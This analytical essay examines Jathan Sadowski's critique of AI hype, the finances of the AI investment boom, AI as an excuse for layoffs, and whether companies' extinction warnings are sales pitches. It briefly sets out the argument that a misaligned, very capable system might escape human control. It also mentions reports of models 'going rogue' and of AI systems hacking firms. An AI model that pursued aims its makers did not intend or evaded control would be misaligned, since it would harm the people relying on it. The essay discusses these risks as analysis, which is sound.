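In March 2025 the show discussed Ongweso's theory of a "Silicon Valley Consensus". He argues that many independent, profit-seeking actors have converged on "overbuilding, overvaluing, and overinvesting", and hope to turn the gains into political power. His theory depends less than Sadowski's on people believing that the construction will pay off, since a chip seller, a landlord and a fund manager can each profit from it while privately doubting that it will.

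The show gave its harshest verdict on 20 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, in an episode titled "The Launch of a Stillborn God". The episode notes on Play Podcasts describe a "massive claims-reality gap" and an industry producing "normal" or "mid" technologies. This was a fair comparison of one launch with the promises before it, but it was wrong about where the technology was heading, since the leading models of 2026 can write and test large programs with little help.

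By November the hosts were discussing mass layoffs at Amazon and Meta. They argued that technology companies were cutting labour costs because they needed to keep over-investing in AI. The notes link to reports that Amazon was aiming to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs and that big technology companies were investing $80 billion in AI. If each Amazon job cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, which would cover only a small part of that investment. The layoffs may have done more to reassure shareholders that managers were controlling costs than to pay for AI.

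In March 2026 the show claimed that two studies of AI in the workplace had vindicated it. By its account, the studies found that AI intensifies and expands people's work instead of lightening it. This supports Sadowski's view of what employers want from machines, but it fits less well with the idea that AI is of little use, because a tool that lets a manager demand more from each worker may be doing what the manager bought it for.

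### AI as an alibi

Sadowski and Ongweso also argue that AI gives people in charge an excuse for what they already wanted to do. A March 2025 episode, "Need to Justify? Need an Alibi? Blame the AI!", discussed police officers who use face recognition as a shortcut around investigating, and employers who use AI to monitor workers and threaten to replace them. In July 2025 the show accused the Trump administration of using AI as an alibi for concentrating wealth and power.

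For a machine to serve as an alibi, other people only need to accept its authority. A police officer who arrests the wrong person after a face-recognition match can blame the software, although the officer chose not to check the match. The technology does not have to be advanced. In March 2026 the show attacked an Australian government algorithm for assessing older people's home care, calling it a computer quiz with rules that nobody could challenge. About 800 people had applied for a review by then, according to an ABC report linked in the show notes.

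Layoffs are the best-documented case. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the term "AI washing" for companies that blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and then came under financial pressure have an obvious motive to do this. Altman has a motive too, since his company would rather not be blamed for unemployment, but his remark is still an unusual concession from someone selling AI. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that cutting junior jobs is a strategic choice even when AI makes it possible.

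The New Daily (2026) reports that the Australian telecoms company Telstra denied that AI had caused its job cuts of July 2025, while its chief executive told investors that AI would materially reduce the workforce by 2030. A company looking for a scapegoat would have blamed AI for the cuts. Telstra instead kept its claims about AI for investors, whose trading sets its share price. The case is therefore better evidence for Sadowski's argument about raising capital than for the claim that companies use AI as an alibi for job cuts.

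Some of the job displacement attributed to AI is real. Anthropic's researchers found that, since ChatGPT launched in 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 per cent less likely to start a job exposed to AI in a given month. The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) cites this finding but calls it tentative, and describes such effects as much narrower than corporate announcements imply. Companies that use AI as an excuse for layoffs are probably harder to challenge in any particular case because the excuse is sometimes true.

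### Demand, capability and productivity

Sadowski's claim that supply drives AI is hard to test with sales figures alone. If a consultant frightens a company's managers into buying AI, supply has driven the purchase, but it appears in the seller's accounts as demand. Renewals are better evidence than first contracts because a customer who has used a product for a year knows what it does.

Capability is easier to test, and there was clear evidence of it even before the show judged GPT-5. The evidence came from mathematics, where a proof's correctness does not depend on what investors believe. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal.

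This success may not carry over to office work. According to the University of Sydney article on Meta and Microsoft, most professional work is messier than coding, with ambiguous briefs, competing interests and results that are hard to verify. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a research report makes the right point, and much office work is more like the report.

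The podcast relies more on arguments about productivity. In August 2025 its notes linked to two articles in The Conversation, one of which called the evidence that AI raises productivity "murky". In October the show claimed that nearly every company was excited about AI but none could work out how it was beneficial or profitable. That claim is too sweeping, but slow productivity gains do count against promises of immediate transformation. They are weaker evidence of what the models can do, because firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, and large gains in a few occupations barely move a national average. The workload studies suggest another reason, which is that output per hour need not rise if AI leads people to do more work in more hours.

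Some critics of the industry think the whole dispute is a distraction. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* grants that there is plenty of hype but argues that rebutting it is largely irrelevant to the most pressing problems with AI. The models' growing abilities strengthen that objection, because a claims clerk has more to fear from software that can do the job.

### Capable and overvalued

A technology can be both useful and overvalued, because its price depends on how much of the benefit its owners will keep. Railways and the internet both changed the world, but the benefit went to customers, and many people who invested at the height of the excitement lost their money.

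The arithmetic of the current boom is demanding. If investors spend an amount *K* on equipment that lasts *n* years and want a yearly return of *r*, the equipment must earn, after running costs,

A = rK / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

every year. Take Doctorow's $1.4 trillion and a return of 10 per cent. If everything lasts five years, A is about $370 billion. If it lasts ten, A is about $230 billion. The industry need not earn all of this by selling AI itself. Meta, for example, planned in 2025 to use people's exchanges with its AI to target advertising, according to a *Financial Times* report that the podcast's notes link to. A buyer who expects sales to grow quickly may also be right to pay a price that looks absurd against this year's income.

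Circular financing makes sales figures harder to interpret. In October 2025 the podcast's notes linked to a Bloomberg feature about the "web of circular deals" (the headline's phrase) involving OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In a simple case, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and the AI company gets its data centre, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The deal can still be sensible, just as it can be sensible for a carmaker to lend money to people who buy its cars. It becomes dangerous when investors treat the sales as independent proof of demand, which is the clearest example of the third step in Sadowski's argument.

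Circular deals between suppliers cannot explain the money that outside businesses pay for AI out of their own earnings. It would be useful to know how much AI revenue comes from these businesses rather than from startups spending venture capital or companies spending their suppliers' investments. If the share is small, or if customers leave when AI prices rise to cover costs, the boom is a bubble in the ordinary sense, with asset prices that depend on finding another buyer. Idle data centres would be further evidence of a bubble, while full ones with customers who renew would be evidence against it.

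Falling prices alone would not show whether AI is useful, and predictions of a crash have a poor record on timing. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, treated the excitement as already fading in 2024, but the podcast was still talking about a "big beautiful bubble" at the end of 2025. Predictions of a crash can't be proven wrong if they give no date, and neither can executives' undated promises of AGI.

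Some investors don't dispute the word "bubble". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble*, reported on two venture capitalists, Cathy Gao and Steve Jang, under a headline that included the defence that "bubbles are good for innovation". There is historical support for this defence, since a bankrupt railway leaves its tracks for the next owner. AI chips wear out and become obsolete much sooner, so a crash would leave less behind, although the buildings, power lines and research would survive. Sadowski's objection would be about who bears the losses. The staff whom venture capitalists lay off have no equivalent of the American tax breaks and legislation that, in Crane's account of the book, limit the investors' own losses.

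## Existential-risk warnings, industry interests and the Luddite alternative

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction. Critics who think AI hype is a way of raising money often see these warnings as more hype, since a machine that could cause human extinction must be very powerful. Sadowski's theory leads naturally to this argument, but he has said little himself about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

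### Sadowski on superhuman AI

In his 2025 interview with Hendrix, Sadowski never mentions extinction, and he brings up the "techno cyber God" of AGI only to explain why the public had turned against Silicon Valley. The industry had spent years pushing cryptocurrency and digital collectibles, which many people found silly, and then announced that AI would upend everyone's life. In his view, companies "kneecapped themselves" by talking about world domination to people who no longer took them seriously. This seems to conflict with the idea that frightening claims are good advertising, though they could both be true if the claims impress investors and put off everyone else.

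Sadowski came closer to the sales-pitch argument before a talk in New Zealand. The Otago Daily Times article *Retain your scepticism of AI* quotes him as saying that AI is pitched as an "almost superhuman force that we can't resist". He was talking about people who hand their writing over to ChatGPT, so he was criticising a feeling of helplessness rather than forecasts of extinction. But a warning that AI might overpower humanity describes the same sort of force.

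The podcast's episode notes on Play Podcasts for the year to June 2026 take no direct position on extinction. The September 2025 episode "To AGI, or Not to AGI" divides Silicon Valley's AI boosters into those who worship AGI, those who want everyday business applications and those who see a power struggle with China. The hosts joke that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, holds all three positions at once. The list omits people who want to stop AGI altogether, presumably because they aren't boosters.

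"The Shinji Problem", an episode from March 2026, covers a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms for AI in weapons and surveillance. Anthropic talks a great deal about safety, but the episode notes argue that the two sides disagreed about what AI can currently do, not about the ethics of weaponised AI. The notes warn listeners against treating Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "righteous purveyor of resistance tech". A week later the hosts discussed a newspaper report that the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude, inside a Palantir system, to select targets for missile strikes in Iran.

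This illustrates the hosts' criticism of corporate AI ethics. If a company objects to a weapon only because the software is unreliable, its objection will end when the software improves. The hosts perhaps separate ethical and technical questions too neatly, since refusing to use a weapon that misidentifies people is an ethical position as well as a technical one.

Sadowski had examined the industry's good causes in a similar way in 2016, when he wrote in *The Guardian* about Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Asking how a proposal benefits its sponsors helps explain why they support it, but is a poor way to judge the proposal itself, because a monthly payment helps people pay their rent regardless of the sponsors' motives.

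### The warning as a sales pitch

Other critics have argued since at least spring 2023 that warnings of extinction serve as a sales pitch for AI. In *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed the technology writer Brian Merchant about a newspaper column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". The argument returned in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) recounts that Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Days later, Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development.

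The critics start from three premises: the companies' own leaders endorse the warnings, the warnings make the product look powerful, and they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. From these premises, critics draw conclusions of very different strength, including that the warnings help the industry, that companies issue them for that purpose, and that the warnings are false.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) claims only that extinction warnings can double as advertising, which could be true even of sincere warnings. Richard Seymour goes much further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their work is "maximally important" and deserves unprecedented investment, and he calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage.

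The evidence that the warnings help AI companies is weaker than expected. Jacobin points out that the warnings haven't hurt business, but the companies have also been selling products that people use, and investors might have paid as much or more without the talk of extinction. The effect probably depends on the audience, since the same warning may persuade a fund manager that the technology is powerful and a voter that somebody ought to stop it.

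### Do companies warn in order to sell?

Most of the largest companies that gain most from AI have played down the risk of extinction, which they would have little reason to do if talk of it were simply good for business. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven when a reporter asked about the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg had met Elon Musk two years earlier to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg worried about what lawmakers would think of companies like Facebook.

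A defender of the sales-pitch theory could reasonably reply that these companies had other things to sell. A start-up that needs billions for a product it hasn't built has more reason to stress the product's future power than a company with an established cloud business. But this reply narrows the theory to a handful of firms.

Sam Altman of OpenAI is the AI company leader whose motives are hardest to judge. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In late 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and a blog post he published in 2024 on AI's future didn't mention extinction. His public statements fit two explanations. His fears may have faded as he learned more, or he may have used them to attract money and staff and dropped them when they became inconvenient.

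Coxon fits badly with the theory that these warnings serve as marketing. He resigned and accused two companies of gambling with people's lives, which would be a strange way to promote the industry, and two more AI employees quit soon after him. Resigning is evidence that someone believes the warning, but they could still be wrong.

Lobbying is another check, because it costs money and has consequences. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation the year before. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The September 2025 podcast episode was prompted by a new $100 million political fund that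 the industry had set up to defend itself in the midterm elections.

This record counts against one popular version of the critique, in which companies spread fear so that governments will write rules that shut out smaller competitors. Companies with that plan would have welcomed the California bill, which exempted developers of cheap models. The record is consistent with the simpler claim that fear helps companies sell their products. A company that wanted to look powerful without giving anything up would warn about extinction in general and oppose any particular law meant to prevent it, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

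### Whether the warnings are true

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a chief executive say that it is. The standard rule for revising a probability is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the danger is real ÷ chance of the statement if it isn't).

If chief executives would say this whether or not the danger is real, because it sells, the ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 10 per cent. If they are one and a half times as likely to say it when the danger is real, the odds become 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent. A commercial motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning would lower the figure below 10 per cent only if companies were more likely to issue such warnings about harmless products than about dangerous ones.

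People with nothing to sell had the same worry long before these companies existed. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good explained how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design an even better machine, which could do the same in turn. He called this process an intelligence explosion.

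The later history of these warnings is more entangled with the industry. According to the magazine Arc, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a research institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI, having declared that his first allegiance was to this future and not to humanity. He then decided that such an AI might destroy humanity. The investor Peter Thiel helped to fund the institute, and Musk said he funded OpenAI because he feared AI. This fear seems to have helped create some of the companies, which did not invent it, so Sadowski's questions about money are relevant to its history.

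Many people who worry about existential risk also want to restrain AI development, which an advertiser would not. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development. Musk signed it and launched his own AI company within months, which is a reason to doubt him but is little evidence about the other signatories.

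### A fellow Luddite's answer

Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites and shares much of Sadowski's outlook, has since added to his 2023 argument. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) still accuses the industry of "doom marketing" and tells readers that AI won't exterminate them. He says they should worry about the companies, which have let their systems hack other firms, supplied governments with machine-made kill lists and sold software meant to replace workers. In his view, AI has done these things because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to.

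This last step is the weakest part of his case, because the fact that people built the machine isn't enough to dismiss the danger. Engineers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. The argument for existential risk requires a very capable system, an aim that differs from what its makers intended, and people who fail to stop it in time. The machine doesn't need malice or a mind of its own. Merchant himself mentions a steady run of headlines in 2026 about models going rogue. Those incidents fall far short of extinction, and the estimates of 10 to 25 per cent that he reports as common among AI engineers are personal guesses.

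Merchant's more original point is that the idea of extinction, though he thinks it false, may help the movement against the big technology companies. He says Coxon's warning spread much further than similar ones in 2023 because the companies have become far richer and people have seen how they behave, what AI is already doing and how data centres burden the places that host them. If he is right, present harms made the talk of extinction more believable, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that such talk distracts from present harms. People who seldom discuss AI came to him with questions about extinction, and he used the occasion to talk about surveillance and jobs. This is one writer's experience, but it shows how interest in extinction can lead to discussion of present harms.

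Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* similarly leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why anyone gives ruthless private companies such power over the future. A left-wing critic can make this argument without deciding whether the executives are sincere.

It also raises the question of why companies that believe in the danger keep building, which Merchant put to the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (2026). Sadowski's political economy offers a good answer. He told Hendrix that technology companies are "the apex capitalists" and will act as capitalists have acted for 300 years. A company that stops loses its customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, so a director may fear the product and still approve the next data centre. Amodei's appeal for cooperation makes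 sense on the same assumption. The podcast added in July 2025 that an arms race with no defined finish line is impossible to win, so no company or country can ever safely stop. This explanation doesn't assume that the companies are hypocritical, and it fits the evidence better than the idea that their warnings are a sales pitch.

### The mechanic and the Luddite

Sadowski's proposals begin with the two figures in the title of his 2025 book: the mechanic, who knows how a machine works and how to repair it, and the Luddite, who knows why someone built it, whose purposes it serves and when to take it apart. He told Hendrix that his first book gave readers conclusions about technology, while the 2025 book tries to teach them to reach their own.

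Sadowski's figure of the mechanic comes from his childhood. At high school in South Dakota, he persuaded his science teacher, who was also a cattle rancher, to teach him to weld during lunch hours. He wants people to be curious about how things work and free to act on that curiosity, though he doesn't think everyone should learn to code. This is why he objects to repair locks like John Deere's.

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Their name later became an insult for anyone who dislikes technology, and Sadowski reclaimed it in his 2021 essay "I'm a Luddite". By his account, they were skilled workers who chose their targets carefully. Two owners might keep the same kind of machine side by side in one factory, and the Luddites would smash the one whose owner underpaid his workers or made the job more dangerous. He says workers had used one of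 these machines, the gig mill, for more than a century and turned against it when owners began using it to exploit them.

Sadowski concludes from this that a machine doesn't deserve to exist if it causes irreparable harm and nobody can feasibly modify it to stop the harm. The factory example supports a slightly different lesson. The Luddites left an identical machine next door alone, so the fault lay with the owner of the one they broke, and they broke it to put pressure on him. In such a case, a new owner or a union contract might do more good than breaking the machine.

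Sadowski mostly accepts this in practice. He calls it cathartic that a crowd smashed and burned a Waymo driverless car in the San Francisco area, but he says societies can no longer solve a technology's problems by smashing it. His favourite modern Luddite is a regulator, Lina Khan. Under her, the US Federal Trade Commission made companies that had acquired data illegally delete both the data and the algorithms they had built from it, which he calls the "literal destruction and disassembly of technologies". This is a good example because a public body had to find a breach of the law before it destroyed anything. It is also fragile, because he was speaking the day before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Khan left the agency soon afterwards.

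Anyone who believes that a future AI could kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to make it safe, has a very strong reason to say it shouldn't exist. If Sadowski accepted those premises, his Luddite test would put him on the same side as the people demanding a ban.

They would still disagree about ownership. The gig mill did good or harm depending on who ran it, but an AI that nobody could control would be as dangerous if a workers' cooperative owned it as if Anthropic did. Sadowski asks whom a machine serves, while researchers who fear extinction ask whether a future machine will reliably serve anyone. Of his two figures, the mechanic is better placed to investigate the researchers' question. The work would be harder than repairing a tractor, because even the engineers who train a large model can't fully explain its behaviour by examining its parts.

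Hendrix praised the book for its attention to how technology companies colonise ideas about the future. Forelle's complaint about the book's broad generalisations also applies to Sadowski's claim in the interview that right-wing beliefs were always crucial to Silicon Valley and that its leaders have merely stopped hiding them. That may be true of some owners, but it leaves out much of the workforce. In November 2025, his own podcast featured an interview with Amazon employees who were organising against the company over climate and AI.

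### Who decides about data

Sadowski's most constructive proposal is democratic control over how organisations collect and use digital data. He argued for it in a 2021 comment in *Nature* with the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. The proposal addresses the problem, in his earlier work on compensation, that data is valuable mainly in bulk.

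Individual consent can't deal with that kind of value. Suppose a tenant refuses to share any data with a property-management platform. The platform can still predict the tenant's behavior from the records of thousands of similar people who agreed, and the landlord can raise the deposit accordingly. A vote or a public body could set a rule for the whole pool of data, for example that health researchers may use it but landlords may not.

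Democratic control carries the risk that a majority will vote for more surveillance. On the podcast in December 2025, the hosts attacked a wave of moral panics about technology that had led governments to put strict limits on users instead of producers. The notes on Play Podcasts link to reports that half of American states make people upload identification or scan their faces to view pornography, and that Australia had banned under-16s from social media. Elected legislatures passed those laws, and a public that controlled its own data could make similar choices, so it would need firm limits on what a majority may collect.
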